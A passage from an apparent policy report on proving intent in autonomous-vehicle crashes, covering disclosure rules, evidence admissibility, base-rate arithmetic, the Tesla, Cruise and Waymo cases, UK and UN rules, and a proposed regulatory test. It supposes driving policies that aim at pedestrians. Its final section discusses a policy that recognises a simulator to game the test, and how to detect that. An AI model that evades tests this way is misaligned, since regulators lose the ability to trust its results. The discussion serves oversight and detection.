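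In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand data and software that are relevant and proportionate to the case. A carmaker will usually object that its code is a trade secret. Judges often respond by issuing a protective order that lets the other side's experts examine the code but not publish it or use it for anything else.

The lawyers also have to act quickly, because companies replace their software and cars overwrite old data. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may also tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. State courts have their own sanctions. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family who asked a Florida court to end a case in their favour, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly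 refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

Prosecutors have stronger tools, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. A corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination under US law, so it can't withhold its records on that ground, although an individual engineer can refuse to testify.

### Disclosure in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to get evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of embeddings.

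The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

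None of them concerns intent. If the carmaker refused to produce its logs, the court would presume that the car was defective, not that it had aimed at the pedestrian. She could win compensation on that basis, but the refusal wouldn't help her learn why the car hit her. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with disclosure rules for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

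Member states must put the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Cars already on the road by then stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure duty, though a substantial software update may make an older car count as a new product.

### Whether a judge would admit the analysis

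Once the pedestrian's expert has the records and has calculated an intention quotient, a US federal judge decides whether the jury may hear about it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, notes that a 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the rule's text because many courts had been leaving such questions to juries.

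Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have also asked whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and what its error rate is. The intention quotient is testable and comes from published research, but nobody knows its error rate.

The experiment with three crosswalk policies can't establish the method's false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags policies that don't aim at pedestrians. The method flagged the policy that aimed at the pedestrian and did not flag the other two. Even if those two had been a random sample of policies that don't aim, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. A method with that rate would still leave two in a row unflagged about 5% of the time, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 such policies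 without a false alarm.

soid raises a different problem. Its answers are proofs, but the step from "it would have waited" to "it was luring another driver" is an interpretation. An expert who presented that step as part of the proof would be overstating it, and the other side's lawyers could ask the judge to exclude it.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, which leaves a gap when someone else presents the result. For example, a police officer might run a packaged tool that prints "evidence of intentional behaviour" and read the printout to the jury. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents such testimony.

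Proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Advisory Committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Civil liberties lawyers told the committee that untested AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases.

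In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it until technical experts had examined it that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee opened its October 15 meeting with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and the pedestrian's expert would have to satisfy only Rule 702.

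The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce the output, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the process, and whether the opposing side has access to it. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

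The intention quotient does well on explanation, because its formula is short and another expert with the same model can repeat the calculation, but it does badly on validation. A company's learned simulator has the opposite weakness if its engineers have tested it extensively but outsiders cannot test it. A carmaker that used its own simulator to show that its policy was careful should expect the pedestrian's lawyers to demand access to it.

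If a self-driving car logs reasons for its actions in words, a court may also have to decide whether the hearsay rule applies to them. The rule generally keeps witnesses from repeating what another person said out of court, because jurors can't see that person cross-examined. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't cover AI output, whereas Bellin would extend it to statements by AI. If a log contained "speed up to reach the pedestrian", a court following Bellin would have to decide whether that sentence counts as the carmaker's own statement, which an opponent may generally use against the carmaker.

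### Why a quotient of 0.75 is not a 75% chance of intent

Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds for a verdict to the legal standard of proof. Most civil claims need only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt". These standards do not necessarily correspond to quotients just above 0.5 and close to 1, respectively.

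A quotient of 0.75 describes how the policy drove, while a standard of proof sets how sure the jury must be about why it drove that way. The indifferent policy in the earlier example scored 0.88 with the pedestrian straight ahead, but anyone who had read its code would have known for certain that it wasn't aiming at her. The badly trained policy that was aiming at her scored about 0.5, and anyone who had seen its reward function would have been just as certain of its aim.

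A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. But to convert a score into the probability that a policy aims at pedestrians, an investigator would need to know how often each kind of policy scores that high and how common each kind is.

### What a flag proves

Suppose that 0.01% of driving policies aim at pedestrians, 10% are indifferent and 89.99% are careful. A test flags 95% of the aiming policies, 20% of the indifferent ones and 2% of the careful ones. These rates are invented, but they describe a better test than anyone has yet demonstrated. Among a million policies, the result would be:

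| Policy | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming | 100 | 95 |
| Indifferent | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Careful | 899,900 | 17,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 38,093 |

Only 95 of the 38,093 flagged policies aim at pedestrians. The flag is informative, since it raises the chance of aiming from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400, but aiming is so rare that false alarms from the other groups far outnumber the true ones.

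The same flag is much better evidence of a lesser fault, that the policy wasn't careful. About 53% of the flagged policies (20,095) are either aiming or indifferent, which is just enough to prove that fault on the civil standard. The chance that a flagged policy aims at pedestrians is still a quarter of one percent.

To show that aiming is more likely than not, the pedestrian's lawyers would need further evidence that is over 400 times as common with aiming policies as with the other flagged policies. Courts generally refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but if it required a 95% probability, the evidence would have to be about 7,600 times as common.

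Running the same test again would add little, since an indifferent policy that scored high because the pedestrian was straight ahead would score high again. A second test has to fail in different cases. Suppose the expert now places the pedestrian at the side of the road, where the car would have to steer toward her to hit her, and this test flags 90% of the aiming policies but only 0.1% of the others that the first test flagged. About 86 aiming policies and 38 others would remain, so the chance that a policy flagged by both tests was aiming would rise to 69%.

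Design records could settle whether the policy aims at pedestrians. If half of the remaining aiming policies had a reward function that rewarded collisions, and only one in a thousand of the others did, finding such a function would raise the chance that this policy aims to hit pedestrians to 99.9%. This assumes that the car was trained with that function. Not finding one would be weaker evidence against aiming, because a policy can learn to aim without being rewarded for collisions, like the one that drove into the crowd to end its trip.

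The starting figure should also be higher when an investigation follows a crash, because policies that aim at people should crash more often. If they were 100 times as likely as other policies to have had a crash like this one, and the test's overall false-alarm rate stayed the same, the chance that the policy aims at people would be 20% after the first flag instead of 0.25%. Evidence of a motive, or of similar crashes by the same fleet, would raise it further.

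A court might not let an expert explain this arithmetic to a jury. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal strongly discouraged asking jurors to combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these calculations. The expert could still report how often the test flags each kind of policy. Jurors who heard that the test "detects 95% of aiming policies", but not how often it raises false alarms, might easily conclude that the car was 95% likely to have aimed.

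### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a jury can decide without deciding what a car's policy aimed at. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was still responsible for watching the road. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

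The two sides fought over the crash data before and during the trial. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. The plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there.

Records like these could help show whether a policy detected a person and did nothing or never detected anyone. In this case, though, Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. An investigator would therefore also have to work out which of the car's actions came from the software and which from McGee.

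In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer had argued that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

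Florida allows punitive damages only when there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a standard of proof between the usual civil and criminal ones. Judge Beth Bloom let the claim go to trial because she thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life". The claim therefore concerned Tesla's recklessness in designing and selling Autopilot, and nobody had to show that the car was trying to hit anyone.

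Intent could still have affected the amount of punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, but removes the cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim. Tesla was the defendant, so even proof that the policy had aimed at the couple would not have removed the cap without evidence that Tesla intended to harm them.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict later that August (Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Among other things, it objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

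Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 those states' attorneys general asked the court to reverse the verdict or cap the punitive award at three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued in a separate brief that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, objects to a legal duty to install features that are not industry standard. It lists the appeal as pending.

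Other cases have ended before a jury could weigh the evidence. Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash in September 2026 (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)). 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the terms are confidential and mentions a June settlement over a pedestrian's death in a crash involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Settlements give courts fewer chances to rule on how experts should analyse such software.

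### How jurors might see the car

Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Jurors will make the same distinction, and experiments suggest that many will readily apply it to a machine.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-driven robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to do harm. The ratings were similar for all three kinds of agent. When given the option, participants were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense.

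In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the same two researchers told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertiliser, and varied the system's abilities between groups. People were more willing to call the system reckless when they thought it had greater cognitive abilities, and the results suggested that a more sophisticated system drew blame away from its human user. A carmaker's lawyers could benefit from that shift, which is what worries critics of asking about the car's intent.

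In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed participants pictures and short descriptions of cars in traffic, some with a driver and some without, and asked how intentional each action was. Average ratings were similar for both, but participants agreed with one another considerably less about the driverless cars. Two juries could therefore watch the same video of a driverless car and reach different conclusions about its intent.

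None of these experiments tested whether people's judgments were correct. Participants in the robot and fertiliser studies read what the agent did and could do, whereas jurors would have to infer this from driving data. People who readily say that a car "meant to" hit someone may say it just as readily of a car that only failed to avoid the person as of one that aimed at them.

### What an expert could say

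An expert can properly describe what the car did, what it would have done in other scenes, and how much the collision probability could have varied. The expert should also give the test's error rates, or say that nobody has measured them, and explain which choices would have changed the result. Judson and colleagues regard labelling a program "reckless" or "pathological" as only the start, because how a court should use the label is a policy question.

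In US federal criminal trials, Rule 704(b) bars experts from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. An expert therefore could not testify that the engineer on trial intended to kill, but the rule does not clearly bar testimony that the driving policy behaved as one that aims at pedestrians would, because the policy is not a defendant. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed testimony that most people who drive drugs across the border know they are carrying them, because the jury still had to decide what the driver on trial knew. By the same reasoning, an expert with supporting data might be allowed to say that engineers rarely reward collisions by accident.

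In careful testimony about the crosswalk crash, an expert might report that the policy hit the pedestrian in 65 of 100 simulations with her at the side of the road. When the expert deleted her from the policy's input, its path would have hit her in 2 of 100. The expert would conclude that the policy was responding to her position in a way that made a collision more likely. The expert would then say whether a misplaced camera could have produced the same pattern, and whether the log rules that out.

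## What a regulator would need from the evidence

An expert could run the same simulations for a regulator before the car has hit anybody. A court usually examines one crash after it has happened, but a regulator can test software before its release, compare whole fleets and demand data without suing anyone. It can also act on a risk without proving whose fault it is.

### Acting on weaker evidence

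In the invented example from the previous section, a flag raised the chance that a policy was aiming at people to only about 0.25%. No court would convict on that, but it could justify a delay. Suppose an aiming policy would do $1 billion of harm if released, and two more weeks of testing would reliably catch it. The delay costs $1 million, including the harm from any crashes the new software would have prevented. It is worth ordering if

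chance of aiming > cost of the delay / harm prevented = 0.1%

By the same rule, a permanent ban costing $500 million would need a 50% chance. A regulator can therefore start with a cheap, reversible step and look for better evidence before taking a drastic one.

To compare fleets, a regulator also needs data on drives where nothing went wrong. If the rules require only crash data, an indifferent car could look as if it were aiming at pedestrians, as the earlier example of pooled encounters showed.

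### Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. A company takes responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet that standard, and the government can require the company to collect and share data. Officials can also order the company to hand over information or to send an employee for questioning, even one who works abroad. They can do this to investigate, among other things, "whether, how or why" a car broke a traffic law. The word "why" seems broad enough to cover a request for the reward function.

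The penalties for the driving itself don't depend on intent. A car commits a "traffic infraction" by doing something that would be an offence if a human were driving, but officials must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that imagined driver. Careless driving still counts, because it doesn't depend on what the driver was thinking. A car that aims at a pedestrian and one that brakes too late can therefore commit the same infraction. The government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or make it compensate the victim. It can also suspend the authorisation while it investigates a suspected infraction.

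The UK Act is stricter about what companies tell the government. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has to provide. A senior manager who went along with the offence could face up to five years in prison, the maximum penalty. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, though a company can defend itself by proving it took all reasonable precautions. If the charge is destroying data to keep it from the government, prosecutors do have to prove intent.

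The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. For example, a company might hide tests in which its car steered towards people at the side of the road. If the car later killed a pedestrian that way, prosecutors could bring the more serious charge without showing what the policy was aiming at.

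The Act also separates finding out what happened from assigning blame. If an engineer admits in a compulsory interview that he rewarded the policy for collisions, prosecutors generally can't use that statement against him, except in cases about offences such as lying to the regulator. Separate government inspectors can investigate what caused an incident, but they are not allowed to determine blame or liability.

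Much of this system has not started yet. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) described as a draft in September. The Act's rules on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

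In London, the government needs the consent of Transport for London before it can grant such a permit. No service had started there by October, when the London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold in London. Companies testing cars in the meantime follow a code of practice under which they should record data. The code is not legally binding, but the Department for Transport (2026) says compliance may count in legal proceedings.

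### The UN rules and vehicle recorders

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can write into their own laws. The United Nations (2026) circulated the UN Regulation on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

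Manufacturers would have to present a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers would also have to test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor it after release. The rules rely on these duties more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules don't set a test for whether a car's policy aims at pedestrians, but a manufacturer could include one in its safety case.

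The rules also require a recorder. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, explains the UN guidelines behind it. For routine events, such as when the car starts or stops driving itself, the recorder stores little more than the time. A collision triggers a fuller record of sensor data, the car's motion, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested.

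The guidelines include the driving system's "intended actions", meaning what it planned to do, not what it was trying to achieve. If the record shows that the software requested hard braking and the car didn't slow down, investigators can look for a fault in the brakes. If the software never requested braking, the policy may have been aiming at the pedestrian, indifferent to them or unaware of them, and the missing request alone won't show which.

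A correction proposed in April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. That window would have covered the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It might miss the start of a plan like that of soid's pathological car, which could wait much longer at an intersection to lure another driver out.

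GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a recorder interface that follows a publicly available standard, so outside investigators should be able to read the data without the manufacturer's tools. The retention period is less settled. The Department for Transport is considering 39 months, which covers the three years that people in Britain usually have to sue for an injury, plus three months to retrieve the data. But it expects to limit any rule to data needed for insurance claims. Insurers mainly need to know whether the car was driving itself, but testing for intent also requires a record of what the car perceived.

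### US crash reports and California permits

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves a driving policy before release. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, whatever the maker intended. To find such defects, it has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order.

Under the version of NHTSA's crash-reporting rule that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The rule applies if the driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The report covers the location, the road conditions, the car's speed and what happened, but it has no field for why the policy acted as it did. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account of the crash confidential.

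California controls access to its roads more directly. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. To deploy a car, the company must certify that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision, in a form nobody can alter. The data must be kept for three years. The DMV can suspend a permit if it finds the cars unsafe or if the company has misrepresented safety information. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

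| Rules | Main records or reports | Bearing on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Data required as a condition of authorisation, plus whatever officials demand | Officials can ask why a car broke the law, but penalties ignore its mental state |
| UN draft Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, recorder data, monitoring after release | Planned actions can separate a decision from a mechanical fault |
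| US Standing General Order | Crash reports | None directly, though repeated crashes may reveal a pattern |
| California permit rules | Thirty seconds of sensor data, kept for three years | Investigators could use the data to rerun the decision |

### What Cruise disclosed

The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023 led to penalties mainly because of what the company told regulators. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her.

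Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff already knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, apparently expecting the video to show it. The firm blamed poor judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive the officials at those meetings.

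Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. The later criminal penalty was for a false report meant to influence the federal investigation. The intent behind a report therefore mattered in the Cruise case, but nobody had to decide what the robotaxi's policy was aiming at.

Under the British offence, prosecutors could have charged a company over a misleading safety report without proving that purpose. They couldn't have used the 14-year version for this pedestrian's injuries, because the misleading report came after she was hurt. That version would apply only if the report hid a risk that later hurt someone else.

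The dispute over the video also shows why a regulator should get the original data. The regulator can't rely on a clip the company chose, even honestly, to tell whether a car responded to a trapped pedestrian.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop sign out while children were getting off. Waymo said its car had been leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus and couldn't see the lights or the sign.

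That explanation points to a perception problem in one unusual position. But by late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district said violations continued after Waymo updated its software in November. Waymo filed a recall in December, and NHTSA is still examining whether it worked.

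These cases don't suggest that the cars were aiming at children, but the software may have either missed the stop signs or detected them and driven on. A remote assistant could also have wrongly told the car that the bus's lights were off. Investigators can't tell which happened by counting violations. They would need to compare what the software detected in each case with what it did, then rerun the decision with the sign clearly visible.

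### A possible test for a regulator

A regulator could combine the methods from earlier sections into a standard test, run before a major software release or after a serious crash. The test below is only an illustration, and its thresholds are invented.

The company first submits the exact software that will run in its cars. The regulator and the company then agree on a simulator and check that it reproduces recorded drives. Before seeing any results, they set the thresholds and choose a comparison set of policies that use only what a real car's sensors could detect.

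An independent tester builds 20 scenes. In ten, the pedestrian is at the side of the road, where the car would have to steer or wait to hit her. In the other ten she is ahead of the car, and the comparison set shows that a careful policy could greatly reduce the risk. The tester runs each scene with the pedestrian in the software's input and again with her deleted, to find how often the resulting path would have hit her anyway. The verdict depends on the difference:

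- If the car's response to her raises the collision probability by more than 0.05 in a scene where she is at the side, the test flags possible aiming.
- If its response lowers the probability by less than 0.05 in a scene where she is ahead, the test flags a lack of care.

An indifferent policy would get only the second flag, because its response changes nothing. An aiming policy should get both. The tester then repeats any flagged scene with the software's perception corrected, to avoid mistaking the effects of a misaligned camera for aiming at pedestrians.

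The tester has 40 probabilities to estimate, two for each scene. If each is accurate to within 0.02, a difference can be wrong by at most 0.04, which is not enough to push an indifferent policy over the threshold for aiming. To be 95% confident that all 40 are that accurate, the tester can allow each a failure chance of 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. The formula for simulation runs given earlier then requires

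ln(2 / 0.00125) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 9,200 runs

for each probability, or about 369,000 in all.

The tester must also publish how often the test is wrong. The regulator could measure this with the blind trial suggested earlier, in which another team trains policies of known types. If the test caught all of 60 aiming policies, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of policies like them. Measuring false alarms would take the roughly 300 non-aiming policies mentioned in the previous section. The policies should resemble the networks in real cars, since an error rate measured on a small crosswalk model might not apply to them.

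| Part of the test | What current or pending rules supply |
|---|---|
| Preserved software | US crash reports ask for the version; British inspectors will be able to forbid changes to evidence |
| Log of what the car perceived | California requires sensor data; UN recorders would add planned actions |
| Agreed simulator | UN rules include simulation, but manufacturers can use their own |
| Comparison set and thresholds | No standard for intent |
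| Scenes where hitting takes effort | No specific requirement |
| Independent tester | British and UN approval involve outside checks, but not this test |
| Published error rate | No standard for intent |

Sensor data and preserved software are most useful together. If the recorder didn't save the software's list of nearby objects, investigators may be able to recreate it by running the same version of the software on the stored sensor data. A newer version might detect a pedestrian that the original missed.

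### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Companies could object that the test costs too much. The simulations would probably cost less than building the scenes and training hundreds of known policies, and several companies could share that work. If each simulation covers 30 seconds of driving in real time, 369,000 of them would take one computer about 128 days, or 100 computers about 31 hours. Recording data also costs money, so TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* describes asking collision investigators which data they must have and which would only be nice to have. For an intent test, the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position is essential.

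Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern, because a driving policy may be a company's most valuable property. The tester could test the policy on the company's premises and publish only the results and the error rates. Under the 2024 Act, British officials who disclose a company's information without authority will commit an offence. Outside researchers couldn't repeat a test done this way, so the regulator should let a second independent team check a sample of the results.

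A company could also try to game the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, by using a driving policy that recognises a simulator. The tester can look for this by replaying ordinary recorded drives in the simulator and checking whether the software drives as it did on the road. The tester can also draw new scenes after the company submits its software, and the regulator can inspect cars at random to confirm that they run the submitted version.

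A policy could still pass while raising the collision risk by just under 0.05. This gap is serious because an increase of 0.04 would cause about 400 extra collisions in 10,000 similar encounters. But a fleet that hit so many people at the side of the road would soon stand out in crash reports, especially if the regulator also knew how many pedestrians it had passed safely.
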